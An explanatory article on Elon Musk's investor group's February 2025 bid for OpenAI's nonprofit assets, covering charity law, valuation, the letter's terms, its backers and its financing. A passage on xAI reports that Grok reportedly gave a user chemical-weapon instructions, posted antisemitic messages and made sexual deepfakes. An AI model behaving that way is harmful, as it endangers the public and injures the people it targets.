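# The February 2025 bid by Elon Musk's investor group to buy OpenAI's nonprofit: its terms and delivery

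## Why control of OpenAI had a price in early 2025

On 10 February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for all the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that controlled the maker of ChatGPT. They made the offer in a four-page letter of intent (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline*). The first buyer listed in the letter was xAI, Musk's AI company and a competitor of OpenAI.

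Nobody can buy a charity the way Musk bought Twitter. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, told Goldman for *Elon Musk's OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty* (2025) that only another nonprofit could own OpenAI, Inc. But a nonprofit can sell its assets, as many nonprofit hospitals have done to for-profit chains. In early 2025, OpenAI, Inc.'s main assets were control of a company and a claim on that company's distant profits. OpenAI was already planning for the nonprofit to give up both in return for shares, so people were putting a price on them.

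### What the nonprofit owned

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a Delaware charity, a research lab with no products that was funded by donations. It received $137 million in cash gifts, according to its blog post on its structure (OpenAI, 2024). By 2019 its leaders thought they would need roughly $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors were not going to supply that much, so OpenAI set up a for-profit arm beneath the charity and took investors' money into it.

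OpenAI (2019) called the new entity a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could share in its profits up to a ceiling, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the ceiling was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower ceilings in later rounds. Someone who invested $10 million at the start could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit.

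Control of OpenAI was separate from investment in it. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit arm through a small company it wholly owned, OpenAI GP LLC, as TechRepublic explains in *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own returns. The nonprofit could also declare that OpenAI had reached AGI. That power mattered commercially because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, would then lose its direct access to AGI models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control could cost billions of dollars*.

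Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit's holdings were worth closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, since outsiders did not know exactly what it held. OpenAI had listed no "controlled entities" in a tax filing. Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's centre for nonprofit law, took this to mean that the nonprofit had a right to no more than half of the company's future profits. Investors had valued the whole company at $157 billion in October 2024, so on her reading the profit claim was worth at most $78.5 billion, not counting the value of control.

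### A restructuring that needed a valuation

The $157 billion valuation came from a round in which investors put in $6.6 billion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in funds at $157-billion valuation*. If OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years, the investors could ask for their money back, with 9% interest according to Transformer.

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company with ordinary shares whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would run the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in it "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors" and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. This initial proposal would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing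 the for-profit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI objected to the word "conversion" because the nonprofit would continue to exist. The initial proposal was still the plan when Musk made his bid. The version that OpenAI completed in October 2025 left the nonprofit in control with a 26% stake, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

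Control of OpenAI had a price because of American charity law. A charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose, and anyone who takes them over for private gain must pay fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Under the December plan, the investors would get ordinary shares, and OpenAI was reportedly going to lift the profit caps as well. The nonprofit would lose control and its claim on all profits above the caps, so both had to be valued.

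Before 10 February, most figures for the nonprofit's compensation were between $30 billion and $40 billion. The Information had reported in October 2024 that the nonprofit would get at least 25% of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. By late January the figure in the talks was about $30 billion, mostly in shares and the rest in cash, with the final price still open, according to a Financial Times report that ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI struggles to price Microsoft stake in deal to become for-profit company* (2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had separately put the premium for control at $30 billion or more, and he wanted it to go to a charity entirely separate from OpenAI. He cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock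 to two foundations after it moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s.

It was disputed whether a buyer had to pay for control at all. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, told Transformer that no law required a buyer to pay for control separately from the nonprofit's share of the company's value. Loui and Horwitz thought the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost, including control. Buyers of ordinary companies typically pay 20–30% extra for control, and occasionally as much as 70%. Obsolete applied 20% and 70% to the $300 billion valuation then under discussion with new investors, which gave a range of $60 billion to $210 billion. This rough estimate probably counts some of the value twice, because investors who had made the restructuring a condition of their money were already pricing in the nonprofit's exit.

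The nonprofit's board had to negotiate the price on the charity's behalf, and one of its members, Sam Altman, was also chief executive of the business. A former employee quoted by the Financial Times saw "an obvious conflict of interest" and doubted that even an arm's-length process could fix it.

### The attorneys general and the January letter

A charity has no shareholders who can sue over a bad price, so that job falls to state attorneys general. OpenAI answered to Kathleen Jennings in Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it had its offices and assets.

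Jennings had begun reviewing the plan by late October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. On 6 December one of Bonta's deputies wrote to OpenAI that its articles of incorporation irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose. He asked how OpenAI meant to transfer those assets and what they were worth, as The Markup reported in *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Jennings set out her own tests in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She would ask whether the charitable purpose of the assets would be lost or impaired, whether the for-profit would keep to that purpose and whether the directors were doing their duty. The deal also had to pass Delaware's "entire fairness" test, which covers the price and how the parties reached it. Loui found this surprisingly firm for Delaware, which usually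 leaves companies alone.

Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, wrote to both attorneys general on 7 January 2025. He asked them to provide for competitive bidding so that the market, not OpenAI's advisers, would set the fair market value of the charity's assets, according to Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction off OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring* (2025). OpenAI replied that "Elon is engaging in lawfare". In a later court filing, OpenAI (2025) called the request an attempt, without legal basis, to force an auction for the benefit of Musk and his associates.

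The letter shows that Musk's side was pressing the valuation argument five weeks before it named a sum. It doesn't establish his motive, because the request for an auction could have come from a donor who wanted the charity to get full value or from a competitor who wanted to buy the assets or make them expensive for someone else. Musk was also inconsistent in his support for the regulators. That same week, *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that he had argued to the court that Delaware had already failed to do its job and could not protect his interests.

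### How an outside bid could raise the price

No auction took place, but a single unsolicited bid could provide some of the same evidence of value. Suppose the board's advisers value the nonprofit's interest at $30 billion. Without a market price for comparison, the attorneys general can only examine the advisers' assumptions. A written offer of $97.375 billion from an outsider gives them a figure to compare with the valuation. The offer is relevant because the test is what a willing buyer would pay, and the bidder claims to be one.

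The board does not have to sell to Musk. But Loui argued that once OpenAI had announced it would compensate the nonprofit for its interest, the board had to consider unsolicited offers and give reasons for rejecting them. She told Goldman that the bid "sets a floor". To settle for less, the board has to persuade two attorneys general that the interest is worth less than the bid, or that the restructuring gives the charity something better than money. If it can't, the nonprofit has to get a larger stake, with the extra shares coming from investors and employees.

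How much that would hurt depends on what the whole company is worth:

| Sum for the nonprofit | Share of a $157 billion company | Share of a $300 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 19% | 10% |
| $37.5 billion | 24% | 12.5% |
| $97.375 billion | 62% | 32% |

At the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, matching the bid in shares would have given the nonprofit most of the company. At the $300 billion valuation that the Japanese firm SoftBank was discussing, it would have given the nonprofit about a third, still about three times the share that $30 billion would buy. Loui noted that $97.4 billion might be a good price for a $157 billion company but too low for a $300 billion one.

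A bid could hurt OpenAI even without changing the price. The investor Tomasz Tunguz told Goldman that even a failed bid would force OpenAI to spend more time on legal questions and with the attorneys general. OpenAI was already working against the two-year deadline.

An offer is weak evidence of value if the buyer lacks the money or would never complete the purchase. Loui thought the weight of Musk's bid with the attorneys general would depend on what he could produce to back it up. A competitor may also have private reasons to pay more than an ordinary buyer would.

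### Why the board could refuse the highest price

Directors of an ordinary company who have decided to sell it are generally supposed to get the best price for shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit board instead had a duty to OpenAI's charter, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, and a sale that damaged the mission would breach that duty whatever the price. In an interview on 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* the day after the bid, Loui said a board could properly ask whether the money was real, whether a sale to the owner of a rival AI company would raise antitrust problems, and whom Musk would want on the nonprofit's board.

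The nonprofit's purpose, under its certificate of incorporation, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A charity with that purpose might reasonably think that $97 billion is a poor substitute for control of a company that may build AGI. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, had already argued in a court brief that this control was "priceless" and that the charity should not sell it at any price.

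This argument also counted against OpenAI's own plan. If control was too important to the mission to sell for $97 billion, the board would struggle to explain why it should give control up for $30 billion in shares. Loui saw a further legal obstacle. A charity can change its purpose only if the old one has become illegal, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new purpose must stay as close to the old as it can. She thought OpenAI could plausibly argue only "impracticable", on the theory that investors would not pay while the nonprofit was in charge, and she called even that "a very tough hurdle". General work in health care and education did not seem to her close to the old purpose of making AGI go well.

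OpenAI answered in court that the PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit, whereas xAI and other competitors did not share it. On that view, the board could let control pass to the PBC and still refuse to let it pass to Musk. The attorneys general would have to accept that a PBC's commitment to the mission is good enough. Loui did not accept this, calling the commitment "purely aspirational" compared with a charity's legal duty.

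### Musk's history with OpenAI and the hearing of 4 February

Musk co-founded OpenAI and co-chaired its first board. He gave about $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), though Toberoff put it at about $45 million in court. OpenAI says he had pledged $1 billion. It also says that in 2017 he demanded a majority stake in the planned for-profit and the job of chief executive, and later proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI is his opponent, although its account quotes his emails at length. His co-founders refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

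Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court, claiming they had betrayed the founding mission. He dropped the case in June and brought a larger one in federal court in August. On 29 November he asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, for a preliminary injunction to stop the restructuring while the case went on. In his motion, he stressed that OpenAI did not have either attorney general's approval and might never get it. OpenAI (2026) reminded the court of this argument in a later filing.

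Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on 4 February 2025. To get the order, Musk had to show that he would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and she called that claim a "stretch", according to O'Brien (2025), in *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*. But she also raised concerns about OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, found it "plausible that what Mr. Musk is saying is true" and said a jury could decide. Loui recalled that the judge also asked why the nonprofit could not carry on as it was, given how much money OpenAI kept raising. OpenAI's side answered that investors would not put in more capital unless the nonprofit gave up control.

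The judge took the request under advisement, Piedmont Exedra reported in *Elon Musk's $97 billion offer for OpenAI's assets*. She had not ruled six days later, when Toberoff sent OpenAI's board the letter of intent.

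## 10 February 2025: how the offer was delivered and what it said

Toberoff (2025) addressed the letter, dated Monday 10 February, to all ten members of OpenAI, Inc.'s board, beginning with its chairman, Bret Taylor, and Altman. He put "Via Email" above their names but did not email the directors themselves. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's board has not received Musk's takeover bid, source says* (2025), he said he had sent the letter to OpenAI's outside lawyers at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. This was a normal route, because the firm was defending OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit and a lawyer normally has to go through the other side's lawyers. But it meant the directors would see the letter only when somebody passed it on.

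The bid became public at 3:39 pm Eastern time, when Toonkel and Jin (2025) reported it in The Wall Street Journal, quoting Toberoff and a statement from Musk that Toberoff had supplied. Toberoff also put out a press statement naming xAI and the six investment firms. By 6:03 pm, when Law360's *Elon Musk-Led Group Makes $97.4B OpenAI Takeover Bid* (2025) appeared, Altman had already replied on X, saying no thank you and offering to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth of the reported bid. Musk had paid $44 billion for Twitter in 2022. Musk answered "swindler" and, in a reply to someone else, called Altman "Scam Altman", according to CNBC's *Musk-led investor group offers $97.4 billion for OpenAI*.

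Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff the same day. Reuters reported that he told them the board had not officially reviewed the offer but planned to reject it in the interest of the mission. He called the offer a "supposed bid", according to The Information's account of the message, which ran in Dawn's *Musk-led group makes $97.4bn bid for control of OpenAI*. On Tuesday, at an AI summit in Paris, he told Reuters that Musk's offer was "another one of his tactics to try to mess with us".

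### Who had the letter, and when

A person familiar with the matter told Reuters on Tuesday that the board still had not received a formal bid. Toberoff replied that it was "outside of our control" whether Altman had shown it to the other directors. Both accounts could be true, since an email could reach Wachtell on Monday without reaching the directors by Tuesday.

Musk's lawyers told the court that Altman had rejected the offer on the board's behalf before the board had seen it, Piedmont Exedra reported. Toberoff later complained that Altman and Taylor had turned the bid down while saying they had not received it, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 Billion Bid for Control of the Company* (2025).

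In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI alleged that Toberoff gave the letter to the Journal before it reached the board, to create "maximum buzz and maximum disruption". That order of events is plausible, because Toberoff said he emailed only the law firm, and the story was out within hours. But the Journal may have worked from a statement rather than the letter itself, since Toonkel and Jin quoted Toberoff and Musk but no clause of the letter.

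OpenAI also treated the date as evidence of motive, because its board was then deliberating on the restructuring, talking to both attorneys general and raising money. The date is weak evidence by itself, since OpenAI had been occupied with the restructuring for months and a sincere bidder would also have wanted to bid before the board settled on a price.

The public had only the press statement until 12 February, when OpenAI's lawyers filed the full letter in Musk's lawsuit. They wanted Gonzalez Rogers, before ruling on Musk's request for an injunction, to consider the letter as proof that he was trying to undermine a competitor. Musk's lawyers called the offer "entirely irrelevant" to that request, according to Piedmont Exedra.

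### The terms

The document is a three-page letter with eight numbered clauses, plus a one-page Exhibit A with the commercial terms. The consortium, called "the Buyer" in the letter, proposed to buy "all assets" of OpenAI, Inc.

After what they called a limited review of selected information, the buyers said they "would expect" to pay "approximately" $97.375 billion. They anticipated paying all of it in cash, and a separate clause dealt with debt financing. They left the deal's structure open until they had looked further into tax and other legal questions.

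The buyers based their price on the assumption that OpenAI's public statements about its "ownership and complete control" of the for-profit companies were accurate. Outsiders could only estimate what the nonprofit held, so the buyers had reason to protect themselves. If an inspection had shown a smaller interest than they had assumed, they would have had grounds to cut the price.

Under clause 2, OpenAI would open its assets, facilities, equipment, books and records to the buyers for due diligence and, on reasonable request, let them speak to staff. Exhibit A adds a full legal, financial and tax review, including an audit, of the nonprofit and the for-profit companies. The buyers also wanted to review OpenAI's financial projections, focusing on what drove revenue growth and EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a common measure of operating profit).

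The results had to satisfy the consortium "in its sole discretion", so it could have inspected everything and withdrawn without giving a reason. Kowatek's TechCrunch article *Elon Musk's full offer letter to buy OpenAI reveals five key details* raised the worry that the inspection could give xAI sensitive information about a competitor and then an excuse to withdraw. The letter has no confidentiality clause. Companies often sign a separate non-disclosure agreement before a seller shares its records, and the consortium may have intended to, but clause 2 does not make access depend on one.

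The buyers expected to close the purchase within 30 days of finishing due diligence, citing their "extensive resources" and familiarity with the industry. This was optimistic, because Exhibit A also made the final terms depend on "any necessary consents or approvals", and Jennings had by then spent more than three months reviewing OpenAI's own plan. A sale to a group led by a rival AI company would probably have needed antitrust review as well.

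The letter also said that each side would pay its own costs, whether or not a deal followed. Once it had signed, OpenAI would use reasonable efforts to keep running the business in the ordinary course. The letter would replace any earlier understanding between the parties, and only a written agreement could change it. Texas law would govern, and disputes would go to the federal court for the Western District of Texas or, if that court lacked jurisdiction, to a state court in Austin. Musk lives in Texas, while OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware charity based in San Francisco.

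### What the letter committed anyone to

The letter did not oblige anyone to buy or sell anything. Clause 1 made the transaction conditional on a definitive agreement acceptable to both sides, and on any further conditions in that agreement. Before a sale, OpenAI would have had to countersign the letter, the buyers would have had to be satisfied with their findings, and the two sides would have had to negotiate a contract and obtain the necessary approvals. The price could also have changed, since Exhibit A leaves "the final price and terms" to the negotiation.

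This is normal for a letter of intent, even from a serious buyer. Toberoff's letter includes no deposit and no fee payable if the deal falls through, though a buyer who expects doubts can offer either.

If OpenAI had signed the letter, it would have taken on most of the immediate duties. It would have had to give the buyers access to its records and keep running the business in the ordinary course. The consortium could then have argued that a restructuring or a $40 billion funding round was not ordinary. Mathews reported that OpenAI "must" grant access to its records, but that would have been true only if it had signed. The buyers would have agreed to little beyond paying their own expenses. The letter has no exclusivity clause, so OpenAI would have stayed free to talk to other bidders.

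The signature page in the filed copy is incomplete. It has four blocks for the buyers below Toberoff's name, although the letter names seven buyers "and others". Each block has the placeholder "[BUYER]" and a blank signature line. OpenAI's block is also blank.

Toberoff told Reuters that Musk and other investors had signed, and Mathews also wrote that Musk had. Even OpenAI stated in its counterclaims that the letter "was signed on behalf of" one investor's fund. The filed copy alone doesn't show that Musk or any investor signed, but clause 5 allows the parties to sign separate copies, so there may be signed pages that weren't filed. A signature would not have bound any of them to buy, but it would have been some evidence of who had agreed to put their name to the offer.

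### 10 May was not a deadline to accept or reject

Mathews reported that the letter set a 10 May deadline for OpenAI to accept or reject the offer, and other outlets described the date as an expiry date. Under clause 7, the letter would lapse at the earliest of four events:

- the two sides signed a definitive agreement;
- 10 May 2025 arrived;
- they agreed in writing to end the letter;
- the buyers received OpenAI's written refusal to negotiate or to enter into a definitive agreement.

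The letter would therefore end no later than 10 May. OpenAI did not have to reply by then, and if it said nothing, the letter would expire. Countersigning would only have started the inspection and negotiations. For a sale to result from the letter, both sides had to complete those steps and sign a definitive agreement within 89 days.

Under the terms of the letter, which Toberoff dated 10 February, a written refusal would immediately void everything except the clause on expenses. OpenAI's lawyer sent a refusal on 14 February, and TheWrap quoted it in *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company*. The consortium could still have made a new offer.

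### Why the nonprofit's assets meant control of the company

"All assets" included OpenAI GP LLC, through which the nonprofit controlled the for-profit business that made ChatGPT. Its buyer would have taken over that control. Obsolete interpreted the bid this way on the day it was announced.

Microsoft, the other investors and the employees would have kept their capped stakes in a company with a new controller. Because the buyers would not have bought those stakes, an offer of $97.375 billion could deliver control of a business that new investors were discussing valuing at $300 billion.

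OpenAI, Inc. would have remained a charity, with a very large sum in cash and no AI company. Piedmont Exedra noted that it would have dwarfed almost every other nonprofit in the country. Toonkel and Jin reported that xAI could merge with OpenAI after a deal. SiliconANGLE's *Consortium led by Elon Musk makes $97.4B offer for OpenAI* (2025) suggested that this might be complicated because xAI is a for-profit company and OpenAI a nonprofit. Buying the assets would have removed much of that difficulty, because the for-profit arm would have left the charity's control before any merger with xAI.

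A sale would also have put the for-profit arm's duty to the mission in doubt, because the nonprofit board could no longer have enforced it. Unless the attorneys general had insisted on a replacement, or the two sides had written one into the definitive agreement, the mission would have depended largely on the buyers' goodwill.

### The promise to beat higher bids

Toberoff told Toonkel and Jin that the investors were prepared to "match or exceed" any higher bid. The statement got a lot of attention because it turned a fixed offer into something like a standing promise to outbid everyone. Obsolete took it as a promise, and OpenAI later cited it as a declared intent to wage a bidding war.

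The press statement was weaker. In the wording Law360 quoted, the group was "prepared to consider matching or exceeding higher bids", which did not commit it to do either. The letter contains neither version. If OpenAI had signed, clause 6 would have made it hard to rely on Toberoff's public remarks, because the letter would have replaced earlier understandings and only a written agreement could have added to it.

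The attorneys general had one approximate figure in writing. Toberoff's remark may have given them some idea of the group's willingness to pay, but not a second figure to hold OpenAI to. There was no auction, so nobody tested that willingness.

### The open-source and safety aim

Musk said in his statement that it was time for OpenAI to return to being the "open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was", and added, "We will make sure that happens." In a longer version, quoted in Cyber Daily's *Altman says no thank you to Musk-led OpenAI buyout bid*, he cited xAI as evidence, saying that it lived by the values he "was promised OpenAI would follow" and that "We've made Grok open source" (Grok is xAI's chatbot and the model family behind it). Toberoff told O'Brien that the buyers wanted to turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit research lab.

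The letter contains no undertaking to release any model or code, no safety commitment and no promise to run the lab as a nonprofit. The words "charity" and "mission" do not appear. OpenAI correctly complained that the letter "did not so much as acknowledge" its mission.

The offer specified a court in Austin but made no promises about safety or open source. The consortium could have offered those later, since letters of intent are mostly about price and process, and Exhibit A leaves room for further "covenants and agreements" in the final contract. But the recipient was a charity's board with a legal duty to its mission, and Musk had spent a year accusing that board of abandoning it. A sentence or two on safety and open source would have been easy to add and would have given the directors a reason to consider the offer further.

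The consortium's lawyers answered that the mission would benefit from the money. According to The Washington Times (2025), they told the court that the offer was "serious" and that the charity would receive the money and use it for its mission. The press statement had said that the funds would be "used exclusively" for the original charitable mission, according to CNBC. Toberoff told The New York Times that OpenAI's leaders were already selling the assets "to themselves at a fraction of what Musk has offered".

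This is the best case for the bid, and part of it is right. As the seller, OpenAI, Inc. would have received the cash. Its founding certificate gives its purpose as providing "funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology. With $97 billion, it could have paid for a great deal of open research and safety work. But the pledge about how the charity would use the money added little, because charity law already required it to spend its assets on its purpose.

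The money also does not help with Musk's promise to change how OpenAI behaved. After a sale, the consortium would have had the models and the power to decide whether to publish them. The charity, even with the cash from the sale, could not have made the new owners open-source anything.

The two halves of the aim, openness and safety, were also in some tension. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, it cannot take them back from someone who misuses them. Musk had agreed in January 2016 when his co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, according to emails that OpenAI quotes in its counterclaims. Neither Musk's statement nor the letter explained which aim would take priority if they conflicted.

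The remaining evidence of what Musk might have done is xAI's conduct. His claim about Grok was partly true. In March 2024 xAI had released the weights of its first model, Grok-1, under a licence that let people use and modify them freely. It had not released the weights of Grok-2, its leading model at the time of the bid, which customers used through a chatbot or a programming interface. In August 2025 it published the weights of Grok 2.5, by then an old model, under a licence that barred people from using them to train other large models. Before the bid, xAI had been more open than OpenAI, which had last released a large language model's weights in 2019. But OpenAI also released two open-weight models in August 2025, under a more permissive licence than Grok 2.5's.

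xAI's record on safety was worse. OpenAI cited an October 2024 study of AI companies' risk management that gave xAI zero out of five because the company had "barely published anything" on the subject. OpenAI also cited press reports that Grok 3, released a week after the bid, had given a user detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. OpenAI chose these examples to hurt an opponent in court, but the study came out before the bid and OpenAI had no role in the score.

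xAI published a draft risk management framework in February 2025 and a full version that August. In between, in July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on X, for which xAI apologised. In January 2026 the mother of one of Musk's children sued xAI over sexual deepfake images that she said Grok had made of her.

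## The backers, Valor's part, and where the money and the price came from

Toberoff's letter named seven buyers "and others". xAI came first, followed by six investment firms under their legal names. News reports mostly used the firms' trading names. For example, InvestmentNews' *Musk wants to buy OpenAI, here's how Altman responded* calls Valor Management LLC "Valor Equity Partners" and Eight Partners VC "8VC".

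| Buyer in the letter | Person behind it | Ties to Musk and his companies |
|---|---|---|
| X.AI Corp. | Elon Musk | Musk's own AI company |
| Baron Capital Group, Inc. | Ron Baron | Investor in Tesla and SpaceX; pledged $100 million towards the Twitter purchase |
| Valor Management LLC | Antonio Gracias | Investor in Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink, The Boring Company and xAI |
| Atreides Management, LP | Gavin Baker | Investor in SpaceX and xAI |
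| Vy Fund III, L.P. | Alexander Tamas of Vy Capital | Investor in Neuralink, The Boring Company and xAI; pledged $700 million towards the Twitter purchase |
| Emanuel Capital Management, LLC | Ari Emanuel, head of the talent group Endeavor | Musk sat on Endeavor's board in 2021–22; no stake documented in the letter or OpenAI's counterclaims |
| Eight Partners VC, LLC | Joe Lonsdale of 8VC | Investor in The Boring Company |

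Lonsdale declined to comment on the bid, and the "others" were still unidentified when OpenAI filed its counterclaims two months later.

In those counterclaims, OpenAI called the investors "close confederates" of Musk, some with large stakes in his companies. Vy did co-lead a $675 million funding round for The Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling business, in 2022, and Valor and 8VC both took part. But close ties don't make the bid a sham. Vy and Baron had also backed the Twitter purchase, which Musk completed, and much the same investors would have been the obvious candidates to fund a real bid for OpenAI.

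The list of backers fits less well with the bid's stated aim, which Toberoff had said was to turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit research lab. Fund managers invest other people's money for a return, and it is hard to see how they would have earned one on $97 billion from such a lab. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in April 2026, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, brought out that Musk had bid with several for-profit investors, Piedmont Exedra reported. Savitt was implying that they would have run the assets for profit.

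### Valor

Valor Management LLC does business as Valor Equity Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago. Antonio Gracias founded and runs the firm, and few outside investors have backed Musk for as long as he has. Valor invested in Tesla in 2005, years before Tesla delivered a car. Gracias sat on Tesla's board from 2007 to 2021 and also joined the board of SpaceX.

Valor was also an investor in xAI by the time of the bid, and xAI had listed it as a backer in both of its $6 billion funding rounds in 2024. Valor later set up Valor Compute Infrastructure, a vehicle that buys AI chips and leases them to xAI, which spares xAI from paying the full price up front. In January 2026 the asset manager Apollo led a $3.5 billion financing for the vehicle, as part of a purchase and lease worth $5.4 billion. That month Valor also joined a $20 billion funding round for xAI, and in February SpaceX bought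 xAI.

Much less is known about Valor's part in the bid for OpenAI. Toberoff named the firm in the letter and in his press statement, but he gave no sum for it or any other buyer. Neither Valor nor Gracias appears to have said publicly how much the firm would have paid.

The letter names Valor's management company, which also does little to show where its money would have come from. A management company chooses and runs investments for a fee, while the money normally sits in separate funds that belong mostly to outside investors. Of the six firms, only Vy appears in the letter as a fund. Before a sale, Valor would have had to either decide which of its funds would pay or raise a new one, as it later did for xAI's chips.

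Valor's stake in xAI also gave it mixed incentives, since it could gain if xAI and OpenAI merged on good terms or if a failed bid slowed OpenAI down. Most of the other firms that had invested in xAI were in the same position.

### The approach to Mark Zuckerberg

On 3 February 2025, a week before the letter, Musk also texted Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, to ask whether he would join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property. Savitt questioned Musk about the text at trial, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. OpenAI had told the court in an August 2025 filing that Musk, in sworn answers, named Zuckerberg as someone he had talked to about the bid, including possible financing. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter.

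This is some of the better evidence that Musk tried to raise a large sum, because Meta had more than $70 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2024. It also shows that he was planning a bid before the court hearing on 4 February. OpenAI's counterclaims instead give the impression that Musk "turned immediately to other means" while he waited for the judge to rule.

But Meta also competed with OpenAI, and in December 2024 it had asked California's attorney general to block the restructuring. Musk could have texted Zuckerberg to seek either money or an ally against OpenAI.

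### What the financing clause promised

The buyers dealt with financing in one sentence of Exhibit A. Toberoff wrote that they would not make "third-party debt financing" a condition of completing the purchase.

A financing contingency lets a buyer withdraw without penalty if it can't raise the money. Sellers dislike such clauses because they can lose a sale after months of work if a bank refuses to lend. The consortium offered to buy without a contingency for loans. If a definitive agreement had included that term, the buyers would have had to pay or break the contract, even if every lender had turned them down.

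The sentence allowed the consortium to borrow most of the $97.375 billion, as long as the sale did not depend on the loans. Musk could also have borrowed against his own shares and invested the proceeds. The sentence did not cover the investors' own money. If one of them had dropped out, nothing in the letter obliged the others to make up the difference. Because the letter was not binding, the buyers were only describing a contract they might later sign.

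OpenAI objected that the letter included no evidence of financing, and the copy filed in court has none attached. Serious bidders often supply letters in which banks and investors commit to lend or contribute specific sums. Musk disclosed such commitments for Twitter in April 2022, a week after he made his offer public. They totaled $46.5 billion, with $25.5 billion in loans and $21 billion in equity that he would provide himself. He had less time with OpenAI, whose board refused after four days, but the consortium could have attached such letters at the start.

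The buyers may have been able to raise the money. xAI could not have paid alone, since its two funding rounds in 2024 had raised $12 billion. Musk was worth roughly $400 billion, but nearly all of it was in shares, and the buyers expected to pay entirely in cash. He would have had to sell shares or borrow on a very large scale, or find others to contribute.

### Ron Baron's $5 million

Ron Baron's is the only individual contribution with a figure attached. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, he told CNBC that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. His firm had pledged $100 million towards Twitter, which cost less than half of what the consortium bid for OpenAI.

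OpenAI's lawyers wrote that Baron became flustered in the interview and admitted that he had done very little work on the project. They added that he at first described the $5 million as his personal money, although the letter named his firm as the buyer. By their account, he also suggested that someone had pitched the project to him as a way to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.

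Those are the only words from the interview that the lawyers put in quotation marks, and the rest is an opponent's paraphrase. Baron may have meant ordinary due diligence, since every buyer wants to see behind the wall before it pays. "Discovery" fits that reading less well, because it is also the term for the evidence that each side of a lawsuit must hand over, and Musk was suing OpenAI. If Baron thought that seeing inside was the purpose of the bid, rather than a step towards a purchase, his words strongly support OpenAI's case. But a man putting in $5 million may not have known what the principal bidder intended. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the pitch came "plainly" from Musk, but they were inferring this.

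### Financial results or a joke

The buyers wrote that they had based their valuation on OpenAI's "historical financial results" and on the projections available to them. OpenAI answered that it had never published projections or given any to Musk or the other named investors, and that none of them had done due diligence.

Both could be right, because newspapers had printed leaked figures that the buyers could have used. In September 2024, The New York Times reported that OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from $3.7 billion that year to $11.6 billion in 2025. But the letter includes no calculation, so nobody can check how the buyers would have got from such figures to $97.375 billion.

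OpenAI offered another explanation, alleging that the price was a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*. It cited a Guardian column by Chris Stokel-Walker.

The idea has some basis. Musk had offered $54.20 a share for Twitter, which was widely taken as a reference to 420, slang for cannabis. He had also named SpaceX's drone ships, the platforms on which its rockets land, after spaceships in Banks's novels (OpenAI wrongly wrote that he had named rockets after them). But the digits 974 appear only when the price is rounded to $97.4 billion, and a bidder who wanted the joke could have offered exactly that. OpenAI cited no message or witness to support the allegation, so it remains a guess.

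### Birchall's testimony and why the judge struck it

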